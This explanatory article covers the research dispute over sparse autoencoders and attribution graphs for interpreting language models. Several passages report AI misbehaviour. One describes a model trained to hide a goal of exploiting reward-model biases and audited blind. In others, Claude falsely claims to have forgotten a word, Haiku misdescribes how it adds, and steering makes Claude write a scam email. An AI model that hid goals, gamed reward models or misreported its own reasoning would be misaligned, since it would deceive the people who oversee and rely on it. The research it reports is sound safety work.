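# The public dispute over sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

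## What sparse autoencoders are and where the argument took place

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to take apart the internal signals of a larger one, usually a language model like those behind Claude and ChatGPT. Engineers design how a language model learns, but nobody chooses one by one the huge collection of numbers that results. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what computation those numbers perform. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), SAEs and their close relatives were by January 2025 the field's most popular way of breaking a model into parts without labelled data. The review has 29 authors, including staff of Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

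The field also argued about SAEs. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had published the most prominent SAE results since October 2023. Other researchers doubted that the pieces an SAE finds are the ones the model computes with, or that finding them does much to make AI systems safer.

### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. An activation is the list of numbers that a layer computes for one token. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a small model in *Towards Monosemanticity*, where each activation they decomposed was a list of 512 numbers.

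The residual stream is the running sum of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to. In the phrase "river bank", for example, an early layer can add numbers at "bank" that reflect the nearby word "river", and every later layer then reads a total that includes those numbers.

A neuron is one hidden unit in a model's MLP layers, the feed-forward layers that process each token separately. For each token, the neuron computes a number, multiplies a fixed list of numbers by it, and adds the result to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. The neuron pushes the model towards the word "John" both when the text concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it concerns John the Evangelist.

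That neuron's two uses at least share a word, but many neurons respond to several things that seem unrelated. These neurons are called polysemantic, and Bricken and colleagues give two examples that researchers have repeated ever since. One neuron in the image model Inception v1 responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Another, in their own small language model, responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. You learn rather little about what a model is doing from seeing a neuron like this fire.

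The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. A direction is a fixed combination of neuron activations, with a set amount for each neuron. In a beginner's example from Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean cat, 1 and 3 mean chair, and 2 and 3 mean bread. Three neurons gain nothing from this because they form only three pairs, but 512 neurons form 130,816. The code fails when several concepts are present at once, because cat and chair together activate all three neurons, and so do cat and bread. The scheme therefore works only if most concepts are absent most of the time, which is what "sparse" means in this field.

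Researchers observe polysemantic neurons, while superposition is a hypothesis about the cause, and neurons can be polysemantic without it. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with a small calculation. Suppose a model has one on-off neuron and the text contains four equally common features, A to D, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and splits its probability evenly among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training reduces loss, so it favours the neuron that fires for both features.

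They concluded that no change of architecture would give a language model fully clean neurons. That left the option of searching a trained model's activations for better units.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

To train an SAE, researchers run the language model over a large body of text, record its activations at one place, and train the SAE to reproduce each activation it receives. Only a few of the SAE's many internal units should be active on any one input. Without this constraint, copying the activations would be trivial. The units are called features. Each has a learned direction, and the full set is called the dictionary.

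The first half of the network, the encoder, computes how active each feature is:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + b_enc)

Here x is the activation and b a learned baseline that the encoder subtracts first. W_enc is a grid of learned numbers with one row per feature, so that each row takes a reading of x − b. The term b_enc shifts each reading up or down, and ReLU turns every negative result into zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from the features that remain:

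x̂ = W_dec f + b

Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. The decoder multiplies each direction by that feature's activation, adds up the results and puts the baseline back. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over the recorded activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the feature activations times a constant λ that the researcher picks.

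In an invented example, the activation has three numbers and the dictionary has four features, so there are more features than dimensions. Researchers have labelled the features "bridges", "tourism", "French" and "computer code". These labels are not part of the SAE; people add them afterwards. The token comes from a French sentence about a bridge, and its activation is x = (1.9, 2.2, 1.7). With b = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the encoder works on x − b = (1.4, 1.7, 1.2). The encoder bias b_enc is −0.2 for every feature. To keep the arithmetic short, each encoder row equals its feature's decoder direction, though real SAEs usually learn the two separately.

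| Feature | Direction | Reading of x − b | After adding −0.2 | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Tourism | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| French | (0, 0, 1) | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Computer code | (−0.6, 0, −0.8) | −1.8 | −2.0 | 0 |

Two features remain active. The decoder adds 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) and 1.0 × (0, 0, 1) to the baseline and gets x̂ = (1.7, 2.1, 1.5). The reconstruction error, x − x̂, is (0.2, 0.1, 0.2), and its squared size is 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.09.

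The "computer code" direction overlaps with the other three. Four directions in three dimensions cannot all be at right angles to one another, so some overlap is unavoidable. The overlap does no harm here because it produces a negative reading, which ReLU removes.

The leftover error comes from the sparsity penalty, not from bad training. With λ = 0.4, the loss in the example is 0.09 + 0.4 × 3.0 = 1.29. Activations of 2.2 for bridges, 0.1 for tourism and 1.2 for French would rebuild x exactly, but they add up to 3.5, so the penalty alone would be 0.4 × 3.5 = 1.40. With these directions and this λ, no set of feature activations gives a lower loss than the one in the table. An SAE with a sparsity penalty will generally leave something out, and how much depends partly on the chosen value of λ.

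Real SAEs are far larger. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on 8 billion activations from the 512 neurons of a one-layer model, with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained theirs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial product. Their three dictionaries held about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals, so the remainder can be much bigger than in the toy case. They also multiplied each feature's penalty by the length of its decoder direction. Without that, training can lower the penalty by making activations tiny and directions long.

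Bricken and colleagues had two reasons for using such a plain encoder, although stronger mathematical methods exist for the same problem. An SAE can handle very large datasets, and a stronger method might recover features that the model itself cannot access. An SAE is built much like an MLP layer, so the model can plausibly recover what the SAE can.

"Feature" can mean either a concept that the model uses or an entry in the SAE's dictionary, and Sharkey and colleagues note that many authors call the entry a "latent" to avoid confusion. Whether the entries match the concepts is a large part of the dispute. Bricken and colleagues were agnostic about whether models are really made of features or features are a convenient description after the fact, though they thought that finding similar features in different models favoured the first view. They also looked for a single metric that would show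 whether an SAE was working, as test loss does elsewhere in machine learning, but found none that satisfied them. The training loss measures how accurately an SAE copies its input and how few entries it uses. It doesn't measure how well the SAE helps researchers understand the model, so they have had to argue about that by other means.

### Probes, steering and automated interpretation

A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations, using labelled examples such as prompts marked harmful or harmless. It learns one direction and scores new text by how far the activation extends along it. The researcher has to name the concept and collect the examples first, which an SAE does not require.

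Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations while it runs. The direction can come from an SAE's decoder or from a method that needs less compute, such as subtracting the average activation on rude text from the average on polite text.

In automated interpretation, a language model writes a label for a feature from texts on which the feature fires, and the label is then scored by how well it predicts the firing. Templeton and colleagues used a related check on four features they had picked as easy to interpret. Claude 3 Opus graded roughly 1,000 activations of each feature by how well the text fitted the proposed description. *NeuronScope* (2026) argues that a single label suits polysemantic neurons badly, because one description of everything that activates them tends to be vague.

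### Where the argument took place

Much of the dispute took place outside journals. Anthropic publishes its interpretability work on its own website, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, without outside referees. The long papers there look like journal articles and come with interactive pages where readers can browse the features. The site also carries short "Circuits Updates", which have much lower standing. In one of them, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) ask readers to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

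Google DeepMind's interpretability team also began publishing informal updates. Nanda (2024) posted the first, *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, which credits Anthropic's updates as the inspiration and contains early steps, replications and negative results that did not meet the team's standard for a paper. The team posts on LessWrong, a public discussion forum, and on the Alignment Forum, a narrower companion site for AI safety research whose posts also appear on LessWrong. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues used the same informal format to report the team's decision to step back from SAEs. LessWrong's moderators then added the post to their curated selection, partly because it reported negative results.

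The quickest exchanges happened on X. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, argued there with Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, over what the March results showed. Marks then copied the thread into the comments on LessWrong, where others joined in. That comment section contains some of the most careful statements of either side's view. Nanda also announced his team's new direction on X in December 2025, and yogesh quoted and answered the announcement in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, published on a personal blog.

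More conventional papers usually appeared first on arXiv, a public server for research that has not yet been peer reviewed, and months later at a conference or in a journal. Sharkey and colleagues' review went up in January 2025 and was published in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* that September. Results could change between versions. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs against simpler classifiers. They presented this work in an early forum post, a paper, a thread on X and the proceedings of ICML, a leading machine learning conference. A second forum post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, describes the paper's results as substantially more negative than those in the early post.

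### Main events

- **4 October 2023:** Anthropic publishes *Towards Monosemanticity*, on a one-layer model.
- **19 April 2024:** Google DeepMind's team names scaling up SAEs as one of its two main goals.
- **21 May 2024:** Anthropic publishes *Scaling Monosemanticity*, on Claude 3 Sonnet.
- **27 January 2025:** *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* appears.
- **February 2025:** *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* appears.
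- **26 March 2025:** Google DeepMind's team announces that it is giving SAE research a lower priority.
- **27 March 2025:** Anthropic publishes two papers on attribution graphs, diagrams of how features contribute to an answer.
- **1 December 2025:** Google DeepMind's team publishes *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.
- **December 2025:** Leo Gao of OpenAI replies with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*.
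- **30 January 2026:** Arora, Wu and colleagues post *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*.
- **October 2026:** Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire publishes the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*.
- **10 November 2026:** Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, also at Goodfire, publish the companion paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*.
- **23 November 2026:** Shone and Dunlap publish their two posts on neurons on Anthropic's alignment blog.
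- **28 November 2026:** inneratom-ai replies to Goodfire on LessWrong with *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*.
- **3 December 2026:** Jack Lindsey sets out the new priorities of Anthropic's team in *Interpretability team priorities update*.

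## The case that learned features are a real advance

Anthropic made its case in three main papers, published in October 2023, May 2024 and March 2025. It claimed that people can understand features more easily than neurons, that changing a feature changes the model's output in the way the feature's label predicts, and that features can reveal things no researcher thought to look for, because nobody has to name a concept before training an SAE. These claims support one another. A label might look right only because of the texts a researcher happened to read, but that is less likely if the label also predicts what happens when someone changes the feature.

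### Features against neurons

Bricken and colleagues had a co-author, Adam Jermyn, score features and neurons without knowing which was which. The features came from a dictionary of 4,096, eight for every neuron in the layer. Many neurons seem to have a single meaning if you look only at the texts that activate them most strongly, so the team divided each unit's range of activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled from all of them. Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. A high score required a confident, specific explanation that fitted both the texts that activated the unit and the tokens it made more likely. The median neuron scored 0, meaning Jermyn could not form a hypothesis about it. The median feature interval scored 12, and the team considered scores above 8 quite interpretable.

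This is a large gap, though it comes from a small sample and a rater with a stake in the result. The team had also set aside 460 features that fired extremely rarely or never. The gap was smaller in an automated version, in which Claude used a description of a unit to predict whether it would make a given token more likely to come next. Its predictions were right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

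The paper's most detailed evidence concerns individual features, which the team chose because they were easy to check. One of them responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. No neuron matches it. The closest one responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is only a small part. When the researchers removed the feature's contribution, the model got worse at predicting Arabic text. An SAE is trained only on activations, without information about what the model does with them afterwards, so this effect is separate evidence that the model uses the feature. Features from a copy of the model with shuffled weights made much less sense.

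They then trained a second language model on the same data from a different random start. The second model's closest match to the Arabic feature had activations that correlated with the original's at 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement. Across all features, the median correlation with the best match was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Neel Nanda, then an outside researcher, trained an SAE on a different one-layer model and reported in a comment published with the paper that the core results seemed to replicate. Nanda also found that more than half of the features fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and that almost all of these detected the same direction, which Nanda could not interpret.

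In *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, the announcement accompanying the paper, Anthropic's team wrote that the next main obstacle to interpreting large language models was "engineering rather than science". The engineering problem was large. By the paper's estimate, a dictionary with 100 features per neuron for one layer of 10,000 neurons would need about 20 billion parameters, and training it might cost more than training the original model. But the paper also listed scientific problems, including the lack of a good metric for SAEs.

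Seven months later, Templeton and colleagues got the method working on Claude 3 Sonnet. They compared a random sample of features with every neuron in the earlier layers. For 82% of the features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3, so the SAE had not simply rediscovered neurons. The features were also more interpretable than neurons, both when the researchers inspected 50 random examples of each by eye and when they used Claude 3 Opus for automated interpretation of 100 of each.

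About 65% of the 34 million features in the largest dictionary never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves roughly 12 million. Larger dictionaries gave finer detail. The single San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest. But the largest had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Sonnet could list all of them. The team thought they had probably found orders of magnitude fewer features than the full set, and that finding the rest with current methods would take much more computing power than training Sonnet had.

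### The argument from steering

To steer Sonnet, the researchers split each activation into the part that the SAE rebuilds and the leftover error. At every token, they set one feature to a chosen value, rebuilt the activation with that value, added the error back unchanged, and let the model continue.

The best-known example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Almost all of its strongest activations occur on references to the bridge. It also activates on descriptions in several languages and on photographs, even though the SAE was trained only on text. Claude normally answers that it has no physical form when asked about it. Anthropic reported in its announcement that Claude instead answered that it was the bridge when the feature was held at ten times its highest recorded value. The researchers had labelled the feature from texts in which it was active and then changed it in conversations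 where it was inactive, so they were testing the label on different cases from the ones they had used to choose it.

One feature for errors in computer code fires on a misspelled variable name in Python, on similar bugs in C and Scheme, and on division by zero, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. When Templeton and colleagues forced its activation high on correct code, the model produced an error message for an error that did not exist. When they forced it far below zero on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have given without the bug. With a small change to the prompt, the model also rewrote the code correctly, although this depended on the exact wording.

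Most of these interventions set features to values they never reached on the SAE's training text. The team suspected that this was necessary because related features are usually active together and the interventions changed only one. This limits what steering can establish, because a direction that affects the model at ten times the feature's maximum might do much less at ordinary strength.

Setting a feature to zero comes closer to testing its ordinary role. The researchers did this with a prompt asking for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, which Sonnet correctly completes with "Sacramento". The five features whose removal most weakened that answer, relative to "Albany", stood for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The Lakers feature was only the 70th most active on the prompt, so a researcher looking only at the most active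 features would probably have missed it. The researchers call the example somewhat cherry-picked, and the same method found nothing interesting on some other prompts.

Anthropic's team looked for features that might bear on safety and found many, including features for security holes in code, deception, power-seeking, flattery, scam emails and biological weapons. Claude ordinarily refuses to write a scam email, but it wrote one when the researchers forced the scam email feature to a high value. In another test, the researchers asked Claude to forget a word. A language model cannot do that on request, but Claude said it had. A feature for inner conflict was active just before the answer. When the researchers raised that feature to twice its maximum, Claude repeated the word and explained that it could not forget it.

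Templeton and colleagues warned that their work "does not show that any features are actually useful for safety", only that many seem as if they might be. A model trained on a vast amount of human writing will have come across liars and killer robots, so features for them are unsurprising. Knowing about lies is also different from being able to lie, and both are different from lying to a user. They thought it more useful to ask when such features become active.

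They also made a small comparison with subtracting average activations, a method that takes less compute. For a few concepts, they applied this method to the same handful of examples that had led them to a feature. They could not interpret any of the resulting directions from the texts that activated them, and in most cases steering with these directions did not have the expected effect. This favours SAEs when examples are scarce. The researchers said it was still unclear whether that was an advantage in practice, since someone who wants to detect a known concept can often collect more examples.

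### Two answers traced through Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs to study how features combine to produce an answer, which a list of active features does not show. They built the graphs from a 30-million-feature stand-in for Claude 3.5 Haiku, treated each graph as a hypothesis, and tested it by changing features in the original model. The graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the paper presents those successes.

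One prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Haiku might have memorised "Austin" from a similar sentence, or it might work out the state first. The graph contained a chain from Dallas features to Texas features, which combined with features for "capital" to favour "Austin". It also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two steps. The researchers then weakened each group of features in turn. With the Dallas features weakened, Haiku named other state capitals. When they weakened the features that prompt it to say a capital, it gave answers that were not capitals. They also suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is hard to explain unless Haiku uses something like "Texas" as an intermediate step, rather than relying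 only on a memorised sentence.

In the second case, the researchers gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before the second line had begun, although the team had expected the model to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features there, Haiku wrote a line ending in "habit". In a poem whose first line was about moonlight, they inserted a "green" feature from another poem, and Haiku ended the second line with "the meadow's verdant green", which did not rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues inserted "green" and "rabbit" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended the line with the inserted word 70% of the time.

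Two further details make this look like planning. In the carrot poem, the intervention worked only at the line break, where the plan appeared in the graph. The "rabbit" features also affected words in the middle of the line, such as "like", which helped set up the ending. Still, the researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they studied. In the rest, they could not tell whether the model had no plan or their tools had missed it.

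### Finding what nobody was looking for

Lindsey and colleagues argue that thinking of something to probe for will often be the hardest step in studying a model, and that it will get harder as models become more capable. They accept that simpler tools may be enough to test a hypothesis once a researcher has one.

Bricken and colleagues already had a small example in 2023. Their dictionary contained three features for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. One responded mainly to letters and another to digits, but the third made no sense at first. One clue was its strong response to the string "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. The feature turned out to fire on base64 that encodes ordinary text. Few people would have thought to build a probe for that in a one-layer model.

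In 2025, researchers found that Haiku adds 36 and 59 using one set of features to estimate the sum and another to work out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. When asked how it got 95, Haiku described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. The feature for adding 6 and 9 also fires in academic citations. In one citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model appears to predict the year by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, which gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

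The researchers also studied a version of the model that colleagues had trained to have a hidden goal of exploiting known biases in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. One feature for these biases was active in all 100 short chats they tried, whatever the subject, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the chat format. They were surprised that the feature was always on in chats, but they knew about the goal in advance, so this wasn't a blind discovery.

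Lindsey and colleagues believe they would not have guessed these mechanisms, but they call this belief subjective, and they did not write down their predictions beforehand. The poem is the best evidence for the belief, because the team had expected the opposite of what it found there.

### How the public heard about it

Early reception was enthusiastic. The software developer Simon Willison (2023) wrote that Anthropic "appear to have made a major breakthrough". In May 2024, Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024) quoted a phrase from Anthropic's announcement, "the first ever detailed look inside a modern, production-grade large language model". VentureBeat's *Anthropic tricked Claude into thinking it was the Golden Gate Bridge* credited the phrase to the paper instead.

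The announcement was bolder than the paper in places. Anthropic said in it that it had "identified how millions of concepts are represented" in Sonnet, and that steering showed the features were probably a faithful part of how the model represents the world. In the paper, Templeton and colleagues also called steering compelling evidence, but they described the underlying theory as useful and not yet well tested. The announcement did include the main limits near the end: the features were a small subset of what the model had learned, and nobody had yet shown they could improve safety.

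Much the same happened in March 2025, when Anthropic wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that Claude "will plan what it will say many words ahead", without mentioning that its researchers had found such plans in only about half of the poems. The company did state that the method captured a fraction of the model's computation even on short prompts, and that understanding the results for one prompt took a few hours of human work. Willison (2025) introduced the new papers as a follow-up to the research behind "the delightful Golden Gate Claude". Kaoutar El Maghraoui, a research scientist at IBM, called the work "fascinating" in IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* and said that IBM had observed similar behaviour in its own models.

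## The case that the results showed little of use for safety

Templeton and colleagues had warned that their paper did not show any feature to be useful for safety. Stephen Casper, a PhD student at MIT, thought this was its main flaw. In a series of posts called the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence, he judged interpretability tools by whether they helped engineers do something practical. AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI safety research, interviewed him about the series and about a paper that applied this standard by testing whether interpretability tools could find trojans, which are harmful behaviours hidden inside a network.

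In a December 2023 LessWrong discussion, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, one participant had set a similar standard. They wanted every research approach to have either a task on which it was useful and getting better or a clear argument for why it would eventually be useful, and they worried about work that had neither.

### Ten predictions

On 5 May 2024, sixteen days before *Scaling Monosemanticity* came out, Casper published ten predictions about Anthropic's next SAE paper. The page for a play-money prediction market on Manifold, *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, reproduces them with his comments.

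| | Prediction, in brief | Probability | Did the paper do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People look at the texts that activate features and judge whether they make sense | 99% | Yes |
| 2 | Researchers pick features that look interpretable and turn them up or down | 95% | Yes |
| 3 | A hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| 4 | Fine-tuning a model through its SAE features, with better results than standard cheap methods | 20% | No |
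| 5 | Showing that a model loses unforeseen harmful abilities when its activations pass through an SAE that never saw them in training | 20% | No |
| 6 | Finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that did occur in the SAE's training data | 25% | No |
| 7 | Finding and fixing a new fault that did not occur there | 5% | No |
| 8 | Using high reconstruction error to flag abnormal cases, such as attempts to get round a model's safeguards | 15% | No |
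| 9 | Training a model to withstand disturbances to its features | 10% | No |
| 10 | Making arbitrary edits to a model, not ones that the features happened to suggest | 5% | No |

The verdicts in the last column are Casper's own, from Casper (2024), *EIS XIII*, which he posted on the day the paper appeared. Everything he had rated above 50% happened and nothing below 50% did. He praised the paper's "brilliant experiments" and still concluded that it had underperformed. His scoring rule gave the paper 1 − p points for each thing it did and −p for each thing it did not do, where p is the probability he had assigned:

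(0.01 + 0.05 + 0.20) − (0.20 + 0.20 + 0.25 + 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.05) = −0.74

Casper's score is the number of items achieved minus the number expected, or 3 − 3.74, a shortfall of less than one item. If the ten items were independent, his own probabilities imply about a one in three chance that none of the last seven would happen. The score is therefore weak evidence that the paper was disappointing, and his criticism has to depend on which items were not achieved.

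### Looking meaningful and being useful

Before the paper came out, Casper had separated the first three items from the rest. He noted that researchers had already done things like the first three, and that doing them again would not show that SAEs could compete with other techniques. As he explained them, most of the later items required the SAE to beat a baseline, meaning a simpler or more established method. For example, removing a harmful behaviour would be useful only if it worked about as well as screening the harmful text out of the training data, and he doubted that it would.

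The scam email feature's effect on Claude is good evidence that the feature is related to scams, but it doesn't show that the feature would help a safety engineer. The engineer wants the model to stop writing scams, including kinds that nobody has tried yet, without getting worse at ordinary email. The paper did not report a test of whether removing the feature would do this. Such a test would count the scams that still get through, measure the damage elsewhere, and compare both results with those from ordinary fine-tuning that used similar resources.

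A commenter asked whether the steering examples already counted as a practical task. Casper replied that they were good experiments, and that he had given the paper credit for item 3 because of them, but that they had two weaknesses. First, he said, the researchers had worked "under a streetlight", finding features first and then choosing edits to suit them. He would have preferred them to start from a fixed list of edits, such as one from earlier work on model editing. Second, they had not compared their edits with any other method. Casper conceded that a fair comparison would be hard, because an SAE takes a lot of computing power before the first edit, but he thought one was still needed.

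Another commenter on *EIS XIII* looked at a feature for AI risk and found texts that were plainly about the subject but activated it only weakly. One was about machines programmed to "destroy all technology other than their own". An alarm based on the feature would miss such texts if its threshold were high, and the commenter thought that the only reasonable threshold might be zero. The commenter acknowledged that the example was hand-picked, so it is better treated as a reason to run a proper test than as a result.

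A more ambitious hope for SAEs was enumerative safety, which means listing all of a model's features and checking that none is dangerous. One commenter thought that using this to rule out a deceptive model would need much harder technology and much more precise results. Anthropic's own figures support that view, because a dictionary that lacks features for two-fifths of London's boroughs could easily lack one for a rare kind of deception.

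### The charge of safety washing

Casper and Anthropic hardly disagreed on the facts described so far. Casper's more serious accusation was about Anthropic's motive. He wrote that he was "beginning to be concerned" that its recent approach to interpretability "might be better explained by safety washing than practical safety work". Safety washing means presenting work as a contribution to safety when it mainly serves an organisation's reputation. Casper called his post a curt editorial, said he hoped to revisit it, and acknowledged that SAEs might well turn out to be useful.

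One reason he gave was that members of the team knew of the demand for baselines and had not met it. Another was that the paper made sweeping statements, such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models", which he thought oversold the experimental results. He also said that Anthropic did not submit the work to peer review, that its staff promoted each new paper heavily, and that it seemed to have arranged for a *New York Times* article to appear on the same day.

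Some of the replies do address motive. One commenter argued that Anthropic could reasonably establish one kind of robustness in this paper and leave other kinds for later, which is an innocent explanation for the missing comparisons. The same commenter would move towards Casper's view if Anthropic made no significant progress on evaluating robustness within a year. Another reply was that a lab should run the scaling experiment because independent researchers can't, whereas they can run some of the missing experiments. This is a fair account of why Anthropic chose to scale up first, but it doesn't fully justify leaving the other experiments to outsiders, who could make comparisons only on open models and not on Claude.

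Casper had said that the publicity gave a false impression. One reply was that eye-catching results draw people into interpretability. Casper had not denied this, and publicity could attract researchers while still giving a false impression. Another commenter thought that people already overrated this team's work, and that this was especially bad in a field where researchers hope to detect subtle and dangerous failures.

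Casper wrote that Anthropic's presentation seemed to have led to a claim in a policy memo that interpretability was solved. Commenters traced the claim to letters from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz to the UK parliament and President Biden. The letters stated that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI models being black boxes. Two people connected with the letters, John Carmack and Martin Casado, later admitted that this was false. Several readers blamed the firm, since Anthropic's researchers had openly listed what remained to be done. Casper called these points "basically fair" but still asked where the misconception had come from, and suggested that researchers write so that others could not misuse their statements.

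The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave the fullest outside reply in *I am the Golden Gate Bridge* (2024). He called Casper's post a useful corrective for people who had become overexcited, but thought it held the paper to "an unreasonable standard". He read Casper as asking whether the technique beats the alternatives in practice, and Anthropic as asking whether it works at all and what it can do. Mowshowitz was confident that the team's main motive was to make real progress on safety, but thought this left open whether Anthropic had oversold the results.

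It seems right to judge motive and overselling separately. The missing baselines are weak evidence about motive, because a sincere team that wanted to get the basic science working first would have published much the same paper as a team interested in headlines. Overselling is easier to check, and Anthropic's announcement did go further than its paper.

### What the prediction market can show

Mowshowitz expected most of the missing items to happen within a year. The Manifold market let people bet on a similar outcome, that by 26 May 2025 there would be evidence that people had publicly accomplished at least eight of the ten items on a model roughly as good as Claude Sonnet. The first three already counted, so a YES required at least five of the other seven. The market probability was 16% at one point while trading was open, and the market resolved NO on 2 June.

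The result shows little more than that the year did not bring the broad run of practical successes an optimist might have hoped for. Any total from three to seven would have produced the same NO, and four of the seven could have satisfied Mowshowitz's "most". The market's creator did not publish a verdict on each item, but presumed that the answer was no and gave people a short time to object. Only 18 people traded. The result also does not distinguish experiments that failed from experiments that nobody ran, and some of the list was of limited interest to interpretability researchers. Casper himself had remarked that items 4 and 5 would not really be interpretability.

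The list also left out at least one relevant kind of test. In March 2025 Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, in which four teams investigated a model without knowing its hidden objective. Three of them found it, using techniques that included SAEs. The May 2024 paper had no such blind test on a safety problem. The 2025 test would not have moved the market, and it does not by itself show that the teams needed the SAEs.

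### Whether models are too complex to explain part by part

Casper thought better experiments might vindicate SAEs, but Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that mechanistic interpretability as a whole was probably a mistake. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Laura Hiscott is a writer. The website AI Frontiers published their essay on 15 May 2025, less than two months after Google DeepMind's team said it was giving SAEs a lower priority.

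Hendrycks and Hiscott begin their argument with complex systems, which have huge numbers of parts with many weak, nonlinear connections. Meteorologists do not predict the weather by tracking each molecule, and psychologists do not explain a decision by adding up the contributions of neurons. People often cannot say why they chose one parking space over another. Hendrycks and Hiscott see no reason to assume that a model's reasoning consists of steps a human could grasp.

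They next argue that an advanced model is too large for a short explanation to capture. Its weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind takes perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could presumably have built something far simpler. A short explanation must therefore leave out the unusual cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer, and those are often the dangerous ones.

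This is a strong argument against the possibility of explaining a whole model briefly, and so against enumerative safety, but a weaker one against explaining a single answer. One sentence can describe Haiku's route from Dallas through Texas to Austin, and it is informative even if it isn't enough to rebuild Haiku. Unusual cases are still a problem, because a mechanism found on one prompt may not be the one that operates on a strange prompt later.

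In AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott also listed earlier disappointments in interpretability. Saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that matter to a model, hardly changed in a 2020 test when researchers set some of the model's layers to random values. In 2021, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern vanished when they switched to another dataset. In a 2023 study of DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, researchers took months to find a group of components involved in one task, and these worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. The last item was SAEs, which Hendrycks and Hiscott said had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. They called the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent" and wanted it to receive fewer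 resources. This record is a good reason for caution about a new method's first results, but the failure of saliency maps is little evidence against SAEs, because saliency maps do not break a model's internal activity into components as SAEs do.

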